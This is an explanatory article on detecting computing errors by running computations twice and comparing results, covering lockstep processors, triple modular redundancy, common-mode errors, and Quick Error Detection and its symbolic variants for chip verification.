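# Error detection in AI systems by duplicated execution and self-consistency checking

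## What does running a system twice detect?

Duplicated execution is a way to find errors in a computing system by running the same computation two or more times, in sequence or in parallel, and comparing the results. It relies on self-consistency, the property that a computation repeated on the same inputs gives the same outputs. When two results differ, at least one is wrong, and an engineer can know this without knowing the right answer.

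Computer makers first used duplicated execution to catch hardware that fails in service. Chip designers later used it to find mistakes in a design before manufacture, and they now apply it to the accelerators that run neural networks. Trained models are harder to check this way because two matching answers may only mean that the model made the same mistake twice.

### Faults, errors and state

A fault is a defect in a system's hardware, design, software or training that can make it compute wrongly. An error is a wrong value in the system's state or output, caused by a fault. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues also define a failure, which occurs when the service that users receive departs from correct service. They count outside disturbances, such as radiation, as faults too. A fault can lie dormant for years until an input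 or condition activates it, and many errors never become failures, because a program may overwrite a bad value before anything reads it.

A specification defines, independently of the system, what the system should output or do. It can be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues describe systems that meet their specification but still behave unacceptably, because the people who wrote it left something out or misunderstood what users needed.

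A system's state is, roughly, everything it holds at a given moment that can affect what it does next. In a small processor with 32 registers, the numbered slots that hold the values a program is working on, an ADD instruction might read registers 4 and 8 and write their sum to register 12. Registers and memory make up the architectural state, the part that instructions can read and write. *A Theoretical Framework for Symbolic Quick Error Detection* (Lonsing, Mitra and Barrett, 2020) defines a correct instruction purely in terms of this part, as one that puts the right value in the output location and leaves every other location unchanged.

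The processor also holds non-architectural state, which its instructions change only as a side effect. An example is the contents of the pipeline, the series of stages in which the processor works on several instructions at once. Two correct runs of a program may differ in this state. It still matters, because a design fault can let leftover pipeline contents corrupt the next instruction's result and put a wrong value in a register that programs read.

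### Testing without a source of correct answers

Testing a system means giving it an input and judging the output, and the judging often takes the most work. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues use the term test oracle for any procedure that separates correct behaviour from incorrect. Researchers have spent decades developing tools that generate test inputs automatically, but these tools don't determine whether the outputs are right. Testers could check outputs against a detailed formal specification, but most testers in industry don't have one, so a person checks the results by hand.

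The difficulty is greater for systems that learn from data. In *A Tale of Two Oracles*, Manino describes it as a paradox: if an oracle could give the correct output for every possible input, people could use the oracle instead of the learned system. This slightly overstates the problem, because an oracle may exist but be too slow or costly for daily use, as a panel of medical experts is. A developer can still consult such an oracle on a sample, but for most inputs there is no oracle output to check against.

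Duplicated execution avoids the need for an oracle because it checks whether two outputs are the same, which is easier than checking whether one is right. Soundness and completeness describe how much is lost by making the easier check. As the terms are used for chips, a check is sound if every violation it reports is a real fault, and complete if it can find every fault of some stated class. Barr and colleagues apply the same words to what an oracle accepts, so their "sound" oracle never passes incorrect behaviour, which is nearly the reverse. In the chip sense, comparing two runs is sound under conditions that engineers can often arrange, but it falls short of completeness.

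### Lockstep, and dual and triple redundancy

In lockstep execution, the most direct form of the method, two processors run the same instructions in step while a comparator checks that their outputs match. Hewlett-Packard's NonStop servers, which handle cash machines, card payments and emergency calls, worked this way for sixteen years, according to Bernick, Bruckert and colleagues in *NonStop Advanced Architecture*. Two microprocessors shared a clock, and hardware compared their outputs after each operation. The processor either delivered the correct result or stopped at once and delivered nothing. The company's target was less than one undetected corruption per processor in a billion hours, at least a hundred times better than it expected of an unchecked microprocessor.

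Lockstep also appears in very small processors. Ibex's *Security Features* page describes an option for security-critical uses that adds a second copy of the core logic, called the shadow core. OpenTitan's *Ibex RISC-V Core Wrapper DV document* lists this dual-core version as part of the OpenTitan chip design. The shadow core receives the main core's inputs slightly late, and the comparator delays the main core's outputs by the same amount before checking them. With this delay, a voltage spike that hits both cores at once reaches them at different points in the computation and is less likely to corrupt both in the same way.

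Designers must also choose what to compare. CHIPS Alliance's *Dual-Core Lockstep (DCLS)* chapter describes a plan for another small processor, the VeeR EL2, in which the shadow core runs two to four clock cycles behind the main core. The plan includes an option to compare a set of registers as well as the outputs, because a wrong register value can take a while to show outside the core. If a program overwrites a register before reading it, the wrong value may never reach the outputs, although the chapter assumes that every such discrepancy eventually does. Comparing registers therefore catches some errors early, but it also catches some that would have done no harm.

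Running two copies of a system, known as dual modular redundancy, can reveal a mismatch but not which copy is wrong. Detection is enough in a NonStop system, where the mismatched processor stops and the others take over its work, but not in a spacecraft with a single computer, where no other computer can take over.

Triple modular redundancy adds a third copy and a voting circuit that passes on the majority result, which masks a fault in any one copy. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, credit the concept to John von Neumann and work out what it buys. Let R be the probability that one copy works, and assume that the copies fail independently and the voter never fails. The trio works if all three copies work, with probability R³, or if exactly one fails, with probability 3R²(1 − R). The sum is

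3R² − 2R³.

For R = 0.999, the trio's reliability is about 0.999997, so the chance of failure drops from one in a thousand to about three in a million. The trio is more reliable than a single copy only if R is above 0.5. Below that, it is less reliable because at least two of the three copies will probably fail.

For that reason Lyons and Vanderkulk recommended voting between small modules rather than whole computers. In their example, a machine must run for as long as an ordinary machine's average time to failure. An ordinary machine does this with probability 0.37, while one divided into 60 triplicated modules with perfect voters does it with probability 0.95. If each voting circuit instead works with probability 0.999, reaching 0.95 takes 67 modules, and past about a thousand modules further division makes the machine less reliable because the voters become the weak point.

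### What comparison assumes

All these arrangements require the copies to receive the same inputs, which is difficult to ensure. In the newer NonStop design that Bernick and colleagues describe, two or three servers run the same instruction stream on separate clocks, and incoming data reaches each server's memory at a slightly different moment. A program that read the data too early could see it on one server and miss it on another, so the operating system blocks access until every server has it. The time of day is also an input. Each server's own timer would give a slightly different reading, so the designers supply one shared value.

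The computation must also be deterministic: equal inputs and equal starting states must lead to equal results. Modern processors may not always meet this condition. A circuit that detects which of two nearly simultaneous signals came first may give different results on two healthy chips, and clocks that vary to save power add further timing differences. Neither affects ordinary programs, but under strict lockstep either one produces a mismatch even though nothing is broken. Such false alarms led the NonStop engineers to drop clock-by-clock comparison.

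The engineers chose to compare only what each server sends out, so they had to decide which parts of the servers' state must match. The servers' memories must match at every output operation. Their caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data, may differ, and one server may retry a failed read while the other does not. The engineers could allow these differences because they could tell from a processor's architecture which differences are harmless.

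The main limit of running a system twice is that it misses common-mode errors, which all copies make in the same way. Avižienis and colleagues describe related faults, which have a common cause and generally produce errors that the detection mechanism cannot tell apart. The cause may be a design mistake that both copies share, or a burst of radiation that strikes both. It may also be in the data that both copies receive. In the VeeR EL2 plan, only the main core has access to memory, and the shadow core works on a delayed copy of what the main core reads. A corrupted word in memory would therefore reach both cores unchanged, and the comparison would not detect it. To save area, Ibex does not duplicate its registers or instruction cache, and protects them with error-detecting codes instead.

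A small calculation shows how much a shared cause can matter. Suppose that each of two copies returns a wrong value with probability 0.001, that they err independently, and that wrong values spread evenly over 1,000 possibilities. A wrong result then gets past the comparison only if both copies err and happen to produce the same wrong value:

0.001 × 0.001 × 1/1,000 = 10⁻⁹.

Now suppose that one error in ten has a cause that affects both copies identically. Each copy is exactly as reliable as before, but a tenth of its errors now turn up in the other copy as well:

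0.1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁴.

Two copies let through one wrong result in ten thousand, about a hundred thousand times more than the one in a billion that the first calculation predicted. The actual rate is only ten times better than that of a single copy with no checking. Coincidences account for most of the undetected errors in the first calculation but almost none in the second.

A third copy does not help if it shares the cause of the error, because it gives the same wrong answer. With the same error rates, the failure probability of triple redundancy rises from three in a million to about a hundred in a million. The one-in-ten share is invented for the example, and the real share is hard to measure because shared errors produce no mismatches. Even a long record of mismatches cannot show how many shared errors occurred. To estimate the share, an engineer needs another source of correct answers,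 which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

### Three kinds of target

Running a system twice works best for detecting transient hardware faults. If a particle strike flips a bit during the first run, a second run moments later, even on the same chip, gives the right value, and the mismatch reveals the error. A second run on a permanently damaged chip may well repeat the error, so detecting permanent damage takes a second piece of hardware. Identical copies are enough in both cases, under the assumption, identified by Avižienis and colleagues, that hardware components fail independently.

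Some design faults appear only in certain contexts. Lonsing and colleagues describe a real processor design in which two multiplications in consecutive clock cycles corrupt the result of the second. Two such chips in lockstep would run the same instructions with the same timing and produce the same wrong number, so the comparator would detect no error. The second multiplication is correct, however, when an addition separates it from the first. A second run can therefore expose the fault if the surrounding instructions differ from those in the first run. Quick Error Detection, a family of techniques that duplicates instructions within a program, uses this effect. Avižienis and colleagues hold that most faults left in large, complex software also depend on context, specifically on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, and that rolling the system back and running it again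 has proved adequate for tolerating them.

Repeating a computation does not detect systematic errors. If a designer misread a multiplier's specification, every copy multiplies wrongly in every context. Similarly, a model that learned a falsehood from its training data may repeat it every time it is asked. For conventional systems, Avižienis and colleagues prescribe separately designed versions of the same function, which helps only to the extent that the designers make different mistakes. The alternative is to check the answer against something outside the system, but learned systems usually lack such a reference.

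## How does Quick Error Detection find faults in processors?

Quick Error Detection (QED) duplicates execution within a single program. It began as a tool for post-silicon validation, in which engineers run test programs on newly manufactured chips to find faults that earlier design checks missed. *Logic Bug Detection and Localization Using Symbolic Quick Error Detection* (Singh, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes how software rewrites such a test so that the processor does nearly every operation twice and compares the results along the way. QED requires no added hardware on the chip.

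### Rewriting a test program

The main rewriting rule, Error Detection using Duplicated Instructions for Validation, splits the registers and memory into two halves, one for the original instructions and one for their duplicates. On a processor with 32 registers, register 17 can be paired with register 1, register 18 with register 2, and so on. The rewritten test starts by putting the same value in each location and its partner. For every original instruction that loads, stores, moves or computes a value, the software adds a duplicate that does the same with the partner locations. The duplicates run in the same order as the originals, and comparison instructions check that the two halves match.

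In a small example from Singh and colleagues, registers 1 to 6 hold the numbers 1 to 6, and registers 17 to 22 hold the same numbers. Three original instructions add registers 2 and 3 to get 5, subtract register 6 from register 5 to get −1, and subtract the second result from the first to get 6, which goes into register 4. Three duplicate instructions repeat this in the upper registers and put their result in register 20. If registers 4 and 20 differ, the program jumps to an error routine.

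The software places further comparisons where values enter or leave a processor core. Just before a store, the test compares the value to be written with its duplicate. Just after a load, it compares the two loaded values before anything uses them. Faults also occur outside the cores, in caches, memory controllers and the connections between them. To catch these, all the cores repeatedly load a chosen set of variables and their duplicates and compare each pair, even if the test does not need the values yet. Branch instructions, which determine what runs next, have no duplicates, so the software numbers each block of the program, and the test checks on entering a block that the previous block can lead to it.

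Engineers also set the minimum and maximum number of original instructions that run before the duplicates and checks begin. Both limits are 3 in the example above. Low limits give quick detection, but the added instructions can hide faults by changing the test. For example, a fault might appear only when a core performs two stores in consecutive clock cycles. If a duplicate runs between the two stores, they are no longer consecutive and the fault doesn't appear. Engineers therefore generate a family of QED tests with different limits from each original test.

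An exact duplicate can also repeat the original's error. Mitra, Singh and Devarajegowda, in *QED & Symbolic QED Pre-silicon Verification, Post-silicon Validation, Industrial Results*, give the example of a processor that computes 1 + 1 as 6. The duplicate would also give 6, so the comparison would pass. They instead multiply the duplicate's inputs by 5 and check that its result is five times the original's. The faulty processor computes 5 + 5 as 14, but five times 6 is 30, so the mismatch reveals the error. An adder would produce both wrong sums if the binary digit worth 4 were stuck at one. This method works only for operations whose results change predictably when the inputs do.

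### Why detection has to be quick

Error detection latency is the time between an error and the first observable failure, such as a crash. Singh and colleagues describe a fault from a commercial multicore chip. When a core wrote to two adjacent cache lines (the blocks in which a cache holds data) within two clock cycles, its cache received the next message from the rest of the chip five cycles late. In one test, the late message was about a variable that another core had just changed, and the first core read the old value from its own cache before the message arrived. Millions of cycles later, it used the old value in code that controls access to shared data, and the system locked up.

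By then little evidence remains, because a trace buffer, a small on-chip memory that records selected signals, typically holds only about a thousand cycles of history. Engineers can run the test again, but interrupts and interactions between cores may make the second run go differently. They can also simulate the chip in full detail, but a simulation of a large design covers fewer than ten clock cycles per second, so a billion cycles would take more than three years. According to Singh and colleagues, tracing a single design fault by hand can take days, weeks or even months.

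Frequent checks also catch errors that would otherwise disappear before the program ends. If a validation program checks only its final results, it can pass even though a register held a wrong value that the program later overwrote with zero. The faulty chip then ships to customers, whose programs may fail. A QED comparison before the overwrite reveals the error.

Mitra and colleagues report measurements on two commercial chips. On an Intel Core i7, QED tests detected four times as many errors as tests without QED, and did so within 10,000 clock cycles instead of after one to ten billion. These errors came from electrical faults, which arise from subtle interactions between a design and its electrical state and often do not repeat. On a Freescale chip, a randomly generated test took 15 billion cycles to reveal a design fault, while the QED version of the test took nine cycles.

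*QED and Symbolic QED* (Devarajegowda, Lonsing and colleagues, 2024) reports that QED shortens latency by up to nine orders of magnitude, about the ratio in the Freescale case, and brings it below 1,000 cycles for most faults. The largest ratios depend partly on how long engineers wait before declaring a chip stuck. Singh and colleagues studied one deadlock in which the latency without QED was 12 billion cycles because they had set a ten-second timeout on a chip designed to run at 1.2 billion cycles per second.

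### A multiplication that fails next to another

QED can detect a design fault only if the test activates it and the two copies then give different results. This depends heavily on the choice of instructions. For example, Lonsing and colleagues describe a multiplier fault that corrupts the second of two back-to-back multiplications. It corresponds to a real fault in RIDECORE, a processor design that can execute instructions out of program order.

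Suppose register 4 and its partner, register 20, both hold 1, and register 12 and its partner, register 28, both hold 2. The test runs a multiplication, an addition and the same multiplication again, then the duplicates of all three. Suppose also that a corrupted multiplication gives 0.

| Step | Instruction | Correct result | Result on the faulty chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | register 15 = register 12 × register 12 | 4 | 4 |
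| 2 | register 12 = register 4 + register 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | register 15 = register 12 × register 12 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | register 31 = register 28 × register 28 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | register 28 = register 20 + register 31 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | register 31 = register 28 × register 28 | 25 | 1 |

Step 4 comes directly after another multiplication, so it gives the wrong value. Step 1, the original it duplicates, had no multiplication before it and gave the right value. The error carries through the next two steps, and the final comparison finds 25 in register 15 and 1 in register 31.

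Without the first multiplication and its duplicate, the test consists of an addition, a multiplication, a duplicate addition and a duplicate multiplication, in that order. If registers 15 and 31 both start at 3, each half computes 1 + 3 = 4 and then 4 × 4 = 16. Because the duplicate addition separates the two multiplications, the fault never appears and the faulty chip passes.

A single multiplication followed immediately by its duplicate would also fail, so length does not make the difference. An engineer who does not yet know about the fault has no particular reason to choose a test in which only one copy of a multiplication directly follows another multiplication.

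### Letting a model checker choose the instructions

Symbolic QED chooses the test instructions with a bounded model checker, a program that searches all behaviours of a design up to a fixed length for one that violates a given property. Here the property is that every original register equals its partner once both copies of the instructions have run. The checker treats the instructions as unknowns and solves for a sequence that breaks this property. It works on the design's description in a hardware language, so engineers can use it before any chip exists.

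Without constraints, the checker would find sequences that break the property even on a correct processor. For instance, it could put 1 in register 1 and 2 in register 17 and report that they differ. Singh and colleagues prevent this by attaching a small piece of logic, the QED module, to the part of the processor that fetches instructions. The module exists only in the model the checker analyses, and engineers can reuse it for any processor with the same instruction set.

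During a search, the checker picks a sequence of original instructions that use only the first half of the registers and memory. The module lets them run until a branch instruction appears. It then waits for the pipeline to empty, feeds in the same sequence with each location replaced by its partner, waits again, and signals that the comparison is due.

The two halves must also match at the start, or the checker will report differences that already existed. Starting the search from the state just after the chip powers up can be slow. The OpenSPARC T2, an open-source chip with eight cores, needs about 600 cycles of start-up instructions to activate all of them. Singh and colleagues instead ran a short QED test in a simulator and copied the resulting register and memory values into the model, which made the search up to five times faster. In *Symbolic Quick Error Detection Using Symbolic Initial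 State for Pre-Silicon Verification*, Fadiheh, Urdahl and colleagues later made the starting state symbolic as well, so the checker solves for its values along with the instructions.

Because the checker tries short sequences before long ones, the first failure it finds is as short as the rules allow. The engineer can then examine a handful of instructions instead of a log of millions. Lonsing and colleagues prove that such a failure always reflects a real fault in their model of a processor. A search that finds no failure is weaker evidence, since a longer sequence might still fail.

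Because the module waits for an empty pipeline, it cannot reproduce the failure in the multiplication example, where the first duplicate ran directly after the last original. The wait also makes the two copies run under more similar conditions, so a fault is more likely to corrupt both in the same way. Singh and colleagues included the wait because all the cores must start their duplicates in the same cycle. Otherwise, one core might read a duplicate variable before another had written it, even though the original read came after the original write, and the comparison would raise a false alarm. They argue that the wait does little harm because the checker can choose from so many original sequences, and they list a more flexible module as future work.

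### Ninety-two faults in a large chip

To evaluate the method, Singh and colleagues put 92 faults into the OpenSPARC T2 design, one at a time. They modelled these on faults in commercial chips that had taken engineers days or weeks to diagnose. For comparison, they used two ordinary test programs, a Fourier transform and a matrix multiplication, which both checked their final results against known answers. In the table, the ranges for the original tests cover both programs, and the trace lengths for Symbolic QED exclude the duplicates.

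| Location of the faults | Share found by the original tests | Average failing trace, original tests | Failing trace, Symbolic QED | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | 50–54% | 534,000–551,000 instructions | 3 instructions | 22–90 minutes |
| Caches, memory controllers and other parts outside the cores | 55–57% | 536,000–1.6 million instructions | 3–4 instructions | 78–188 minutes |
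| Power management | 67% | 213,000–236,000 instructions | 5 instructions | 205–333 minutes |

Symbolic QED found all 92 faults, and so did the two programs after QED rewriting. But the rewritten programs could narrow down the location only for faults in the cores, and their failing traces still averaged tens of thousands of instructions.

The perfect score applies to faults that a few instructions can trigger. Eighty of the 92 faults combined one of eight triggers, such as two cache misses within two cycles, with various effects. For the other 12, which were power-management faults, the researchers chose a sequence of five instructions as the trigger, so the shortest possible trace was five instructions long. Ordinary programs may rarely contain such sequences, but a search that tries every short sequence will find them if it runs long enough.

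The full design, with 500 million transistors, was too large for the model checker to load. Singh and colleagues made smaller versions by repeatedly halving the number of cores, cache banks and other repeated parts, and removing parts the rest could work without. Any version with at least one core can run the QED comparison. They searched nine versions in parallel, and the smallest one that failed showed roughly where the fault was. That version had a single core for 26% of the faults, and a core, one cache bank and the link between them for 57%. For the other 17%, it had two cores and two cache banks.

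### Faults that take longer to reach

The checker could not handle sequences of more than 17 instructions on this design, so Singh and colleagues also tested three faults that take long instruction sequences to trigger. One appeared only when 30 registers all held −1. Symbolic QED timed out on all three, but a QED version of the matrix multiplication program detected them.

The researchers then combined the two methods. For the register fault, they reran the program, stopped it near the point of detection, and gave the checker the register and memory contents as its starting state. The first attempt failed because the program had already loaded new values into the registers. They succeeded with a slightly earlier state, in which 27 of the registers already held −1. The checker set the remaining three and returned a five-instruction trace within an hour.

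The other two faults depended on a sequence of 25 instructions and on the state of a cache. For these, the researchers also had to simulate the chip's internal state. The checker then returned a single load instruction that exposed an error already in the cache. They traced the cause to a stretch of about 100 instructions by trying earlier starting points. Narrowing it further would have taken more debugging.

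Electrical faults in manufactured chips need a different approach, because the design may be correct. *E-QED* (Singh, Barrett and Mitra, 2017) combines QED tests with formal analysis to locate these faults. Mitra and colleagues report that the method took about nine hours on the OpenSPARC T2 to narrow the search from a million flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) to 18 candidates.

### The Infineon study

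The best evidence from industry comes from Infineon, a chip maker whose engineers had spent five years verifying 16 versions of a small processor core for cars. The core has 60 instructions and about 70,000 logic gates, and is used in products such as airbag systems and pressure monitors. In *Symbolic QED Pre-silicon Verification for Automotive Microcontroller Cores*, Singh, Devarajegowda and colleagues (2019) applied Symbolic QED to these designs and compared the results with the company's records.

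Infineon's existing process included formal verification with a separate property for each instruction. Under the ADD property, which Mitra and colleagues reproduce, if the core decodes an ADD in one cycle, the result in the next cycle must equal the sum of the two inputs. This does not hold while a branch is taking effect, so a model checker reports a false alarm. After an engineer excludes that case, the checker reports another false alarm when the pipeline stalls. Each exclusion takes work, and one that is too broad can hide a real fault. The QED property does not specify what ADD should compute, so it needs no such exclusions.

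Symbolic QED detected every design fault in Infineon's records, each within 20 seconds and with a trace of ten instructions or fewer. For a new design, verification effort fell from 17 person-months to eight person-weeks. Most of Infineon's designs are revisions of earlier ones, for which Mitra and colleagues report a drop from six person-months to two person-days, or about a 60-fold reduction. Devarajegowda and colleagues later reported an 80-fold reduction for revisions. The 17 person-months cover formal verification and random simulation, but apparently not another ten that Mitra and colleagues list for simulation tests by the design engineers, so the comparison may understate the effort of the existing process.

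Symbolic QED also found faults that Infineon had not recorded, equal to 7% of the number it had recorded. Singh, Devarajegowda and colleagues caution that Infineon's process may have caught these too. That is plausible, because the design engineers did not record the errors they found in their own tests before handing a design over for verification. Mitra and colleagues label the additional faults specification errors but do not describe them. Comparing two copies can expose a specification error only if the error makes the copies behave differently, for example because an instruction's result depends on what ran before it.

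## How can one universal property replace a written specification?

To verify a processor formally, engineers usually write a separate set of properties for each design. Fadiheh and colleagues cite a rate of about 2,000 lines of design code per person-month for this work. Verifying Aquarius, an open-source processor with a five-stage pipeline, took three person-months. Lonsing and colleagues point out that a finished set of properties may also have gaps, which would leave some faults undetected.

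A universal property is one that every correct design of a given kind must have, so engineers do not need to rewrite it for each design. *Self-consistency checking* (Jones, Seger and Dill, 1996) introduced such a property for circuits. The method compares a circuit's behaviour in two modes or environments, which lets engineers simulate the circuit symbolically (with variables in place of particular input values) without a concrete specification. Lonsing and colleagues describe its use on processors. The engineer takes a sequence of instructions and makes a second version, for example by inserting no-operations, which take up time but compute nothing. Both versions should give the same result. The engineer must also define which internal states count as equivalent, a step that the later QED comparison avoids.

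In *Self Consistency in Practice*, Jones (2002) applied the method to two Intel circuits and found faults. The first circuit retires instructions in the Pentium Pro after they have been executed out of order, and the second works out instruction lengths in another processor. The catalogue summary of his book, *Symbolic Simulation Methods for Industrial Formal Verification*, describes self-consistency as a technique for deriving a specification from the design itself. In effect, the circuit's behaviour in an easy setting becomes the reference for its behaviour in a hard one, so any fault already present in the easy setting becomes part of the reference.

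### A model of a processor

Lonsing and colleagues worked out what a QED comparison can prove, using a simplified model of a processor. The architectural state assigns a value to every location (register or memory cell). An instruction has an operation, two input locations and one output location, and executing it moves the processor from one state to the next.

The proof uses a specification to define what counts as a fault, although nobody has to write one. For each operation, the specification contains a function f that turns two input values into an output value. Let s(x) be the value at location x in state s. Suppose that an instruction with input locations a and b and output location c takes the processor from state s to state t. The instruction meets the specification if

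t(c) = f(s(a), s(b)), and t(x) = s(x) for every other location x.

f depends only on the two input values, so the same operation on equal values must give equal results, regardless of where the processor stores the values or what it executed before. The specification places no condition on non-architectural state.

Every QED test pairs each original location x with a duplicate, x′. A state s is QED-consistent if s(x) = s(x′) for every pair. Any one-to-one pairing works, so a test could pair each even-numbered register with the next odd-numbered one. In the basic test, all the original instructions run before their duplicates, and the test fails if a consistent starting state leads to an inconsistent final state.

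### Why a mismatch proves a fault

Suppose that every instruction in a test meets the specification.

1. The originals write only to original locations. When they finish, each duplicate location still holds its starting value, which was also its partner's starting value.
2. The first duplicate therefore reads the same values that the first original read. It performs the same operation, so it writes the same result to the partner location. The second duplicate then reads the same values that the second original read, and so on to the end of the sequence.
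3. The duplicates write only to duplicate locations, so the originals' results are still in place at the end. Every location matches its partner.

If every instruction meets the specification, a consistent start leads to a consistent end, so a mismatch at the end of a test shows that at least one instruction did not meet it. The only fact about f used here is that it is a function of the two inputs. A mismatch therefore shows that the processor violates every specification of this form, so an engineer can tell that it is faulty without knowing what ADD should compute. The check needs only basic information, such as register names, which software can extract from a description of the instruction set.

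Some legitimate instructions do not have this form. An instruction that reads a cycle counter should return a different value the second time, so a QED test has to leave it out. The model is also simplified so that every instruction finishes in a single step. Lonsing and colleagues expect their results to apply to more detailed models of pipelined and multi-core processors, but leave the details to future work.

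The proof starts from an initial state, in which no earlier instruction is still running. Fadiheh and colleagues saw that if the model checker could start from any state, it could start with half-finished instructions in the pipeline. These instructions could later write mismatched values into the registers, causing the checker to report a fault in a correct processor.

### Which faults have a failing test

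Soundness does not determine how many faults escape detection. In the model, a fault consists of an instruction and the set of reachable states in which that instruction writes a wrong value or changes a location it should leave alone. Lonsing and colleagues describe a kind of test that is certain to expose such a fault, if the test can be constructed.

The test begins with an original instruction that works correctly in the initial state. More original instructions then put the processor in a state that triggers the fault. The duplicate of the first instruction runs next and produces a wrong result. For the multiplier that corrupts the second of two back-to-back multiplications, the test needs no additional originals because the first multiplication triggers the fault.

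The right and wrong results must both remain intact until they are compared. Lonsing and colleagues consider this a mild condition, since an engineer can choose which registers to pair. A stricter condition is that the original instructions setting up the fault cannot write to the registers that the faulty duplicate reads.

This excludes an important class of faults in forwarding logic, the circuitry that passes a result straight to the next instruction before it reaches a register. Suppose registers 1, 2 and 3 hold 0, 2 and 3, and registers 17, 18 and 19 hold the same values. One original instruction adds registers 2 and 3 into register 1, and the next doubles register 1 into register 4. On a chip with faulty forwarding, the second instruction reads the old value of register 1, so it writes 0 instead of 10. The duplicate instructions have the same dependence and timing, so they also write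 0 to register 20. Registers 4 and 20 match, and the test passes.

Inserting a no-operation between the two duplicates, as Jones and colleagues had done, solves the problem. The sum then reaches register 17 before the next instruction reads it, so the doubling gives 10, and register 4 holds 0 while register 20 holds 10 when the two are compared. Lonsing and colleagues state, without giving the proof, that tests with added no-operations can expose a general class of forwarding faults.

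Interleaving the duplicates with the originals exposes more faults. For example, the short test of an addition and a multiplication misses the multiplier fault when the duplicates come last, but detects it when each duplicate runs directly after its original. Lonsing and colleagues report that implementations of Symbolic QED search all tests with both extensions, and that case studies have found no faults that escape them except single-instruction bugs, which do not depend on what ran before.

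### What full completeness requires

One can still invent a processor with a fault that all these tests miss. To close this gap, Lonsing and colleagues add a soft-reset instruction, which returns the non-architectural state to its initial value but leaves registers and memory unchanged. A soft reset runs before every duplicate, so each duplicate runs as if it were the first instruction after start-up, but with the current register values.

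The method also requires the processor to be single-instruction correct, meaning that every instruction gives the right result when run from an initial state. All the duplicates then give right results, so if the originals trigger the fault and corrupt only original locations, the two halves differ and the test fails.

A few contrived faults remain. A trigger might need more than half of all the registers, for instance, which would leave too few for the duplicates. A hard reset, which returns the entire processor to a chosen initial state, removes the need to divide the registers. The test then has five steps:

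1. Run a sequence of instructions, the last of which triggers the fault, and record the results.
2. Perform a hard reset to the original starting state.
3. Run the same sequence again, but stop before the last instruction.
4. Perform a soft reset.
5. Run the last instruction and compare the results with the record.

The second run executes the same instructions from the same state as the first, so it reaches the same register values. After the soft reset, the last instruction runs from an initial state and gives the right result instead of the wrong one it gave in the first run. Lonsing and colleagues conclude that a processor is correct if it is single-instruction correct and no test of this kind fails.

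The theorem covers sequences of every length, whereas a bounded model checker checks them only up to a fixed length. Resets also need support, either in the hardware or, as Lonsing and colleagues suggest, in software inside the model checker. Checking single-instruction correctness requires knowing what each instruction should compute, which the comparison doesn't show. An engineer therefore still has to specify each instruction on its own, but not the many ways instructions can interact.

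### Two copies side by side

Self-consistency is a relation between two runs. A run in which a processor computes 5 + 3 as 9 violates it only when compared with a run that gives a different result, such as 8. A model checker normally searches for a single run that reaches a bad state, so engineers must combine the two runs into one.

Symbolic QED performs the two runs one after the other in the same processor and keeps them apart by giving each run half of the registers. Engineers can instead use self-composition, joining a system to a copy of itself and checking whether the two can ever disagree. Lonsing and colleagues note that security researchers use self-composition to verify secure information flow. In this check, the two copies of a program receive the same public inputs but different secrets. If their public outputs differ, an observer could learn something about the secret.

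Fadiheh and colleagues applied this idea to processors in S²QED. Both copies execute the same instruction. In one copy, only no-operations surround it. In the other, the pipeline may start in any state and hold any mixture of earlier instructions, as long as these leave the two sets of registers matching. The model checker must then prove that the registers still match after the instruction has written its result. If they do, the result does not depend on what ran before. The copy with the nearly empty pipeline plays much the same role as a soft reset.

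This arrangement lets the checker avoid searching long programs. A fault may appear only after a long sequence of instructions, but the checker can start the second copy in the state that such a sequence would produce. Every instruction in Aquarius finishes within seven clock cycles, so a search of seven cycles covers QED tests of any length.

Fadiheh and colleagues put 19 faults into Aquarius, and S²QED detected each in less than a minute. One fault appeared only when 14 registers held a particular value and two consecutive cycles wrote to the same register. Symbolic QED could not detect that fault because loading the registers took too many instructions.

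On the fault-free design, S²QED completed its proof in about four and a half hours. Symbolic QED needed 42 hours to search a window of 14 cycles, and that search could not rule out faults that take longer to appear.

Setting up S²QED took ten person-hours, compared with three person-months for the hand-written properties. However, S²QED establishes only that each instruction computes the same thing in every context, while the hand-written properties also establish what it computes. S²QED also requires some knowledge of the design, including which signals control writes to registers. Fadiheh and colleagues expected it to reach its limits on processors that execute instructions fully out of order.

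### A processor that is consistently wrong

Suppose a design mistake makes ADD always subtract. The original computes 5 + 3 as 2 and the duplicate also gives 2, so the check passes no matter which instructions surround them.

According to the soundness proof, a mismatch means that the processor violates every specification. A processor that always subtracts when it executes ADD fully meets a specification in which ADD means subtraction, so it can never produce a mismatch. This is why the check is sound without reference to a specification, and also why it cannot detect a processor that correctly implements the wrong one.

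*TIUP* (Li, Ci and Yang, 2024) uses the same example and adds one about branches. If a branch instruction goes the wrong way in both the original and the duplicate sequence, the results still match. The paper calls such missed faults "false positives", presumably because the check wrongly gives a positive verdict on the design, though most authors would call them false negatives.

Fadiheh and colleagues argue that faults of this kind are easy to find by simulation because they occur in every context. This is convincing for an ADD that always subtracts, since almost any test with a known answer would reveal it, but less so for a multiplier that errs on only a few input values. Two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, about 18 billion billion, and a simulation can try only a tiny fraction of them.

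The direct remedy is to check each instruction separately. An engineer writes a property for each operation, as Infineon's engineers did, but the model checker tests it only from initial states. This is much easier than verifying the whole processor, because no earlier instruction can interfere. These checks also establish the single-instruction correctness that the completeness theorem requires. Multiplication is still computationally hard to check, but engineers have specialised methods for it.

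C-S²QED extends S²QED by adding a formal description of each instruction. Li and colleagues criticize it because its properties are no longer universal. They looked for a way to detect single-instruction bugs while keeping properties that apply to any processor.

### Checking identities instead of repetitions

Their method, TIUP, tests tautologies, which are statements that hold for all values of their variables. A simple example is

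(a + b) − b = a.

With a = 5 and b = 3, a processor whose ADD always subtracts computes 5 − 3 = 2 and then 2 − 3 = −1. The answer should be 5, so the check fails. The engineer only has to know how addition and subtraction relate, not the value of 5 + 3.

Li and colleagues use the identity x − y − z = x − (y + z). For x = 10, y = 3 and z = 2, both sides should equal 5. If ADD subtracts, the right-hand side becomes 10 − (3 − 2) = 9. For memory, they check that a load returns the value the program just stored at the same address.

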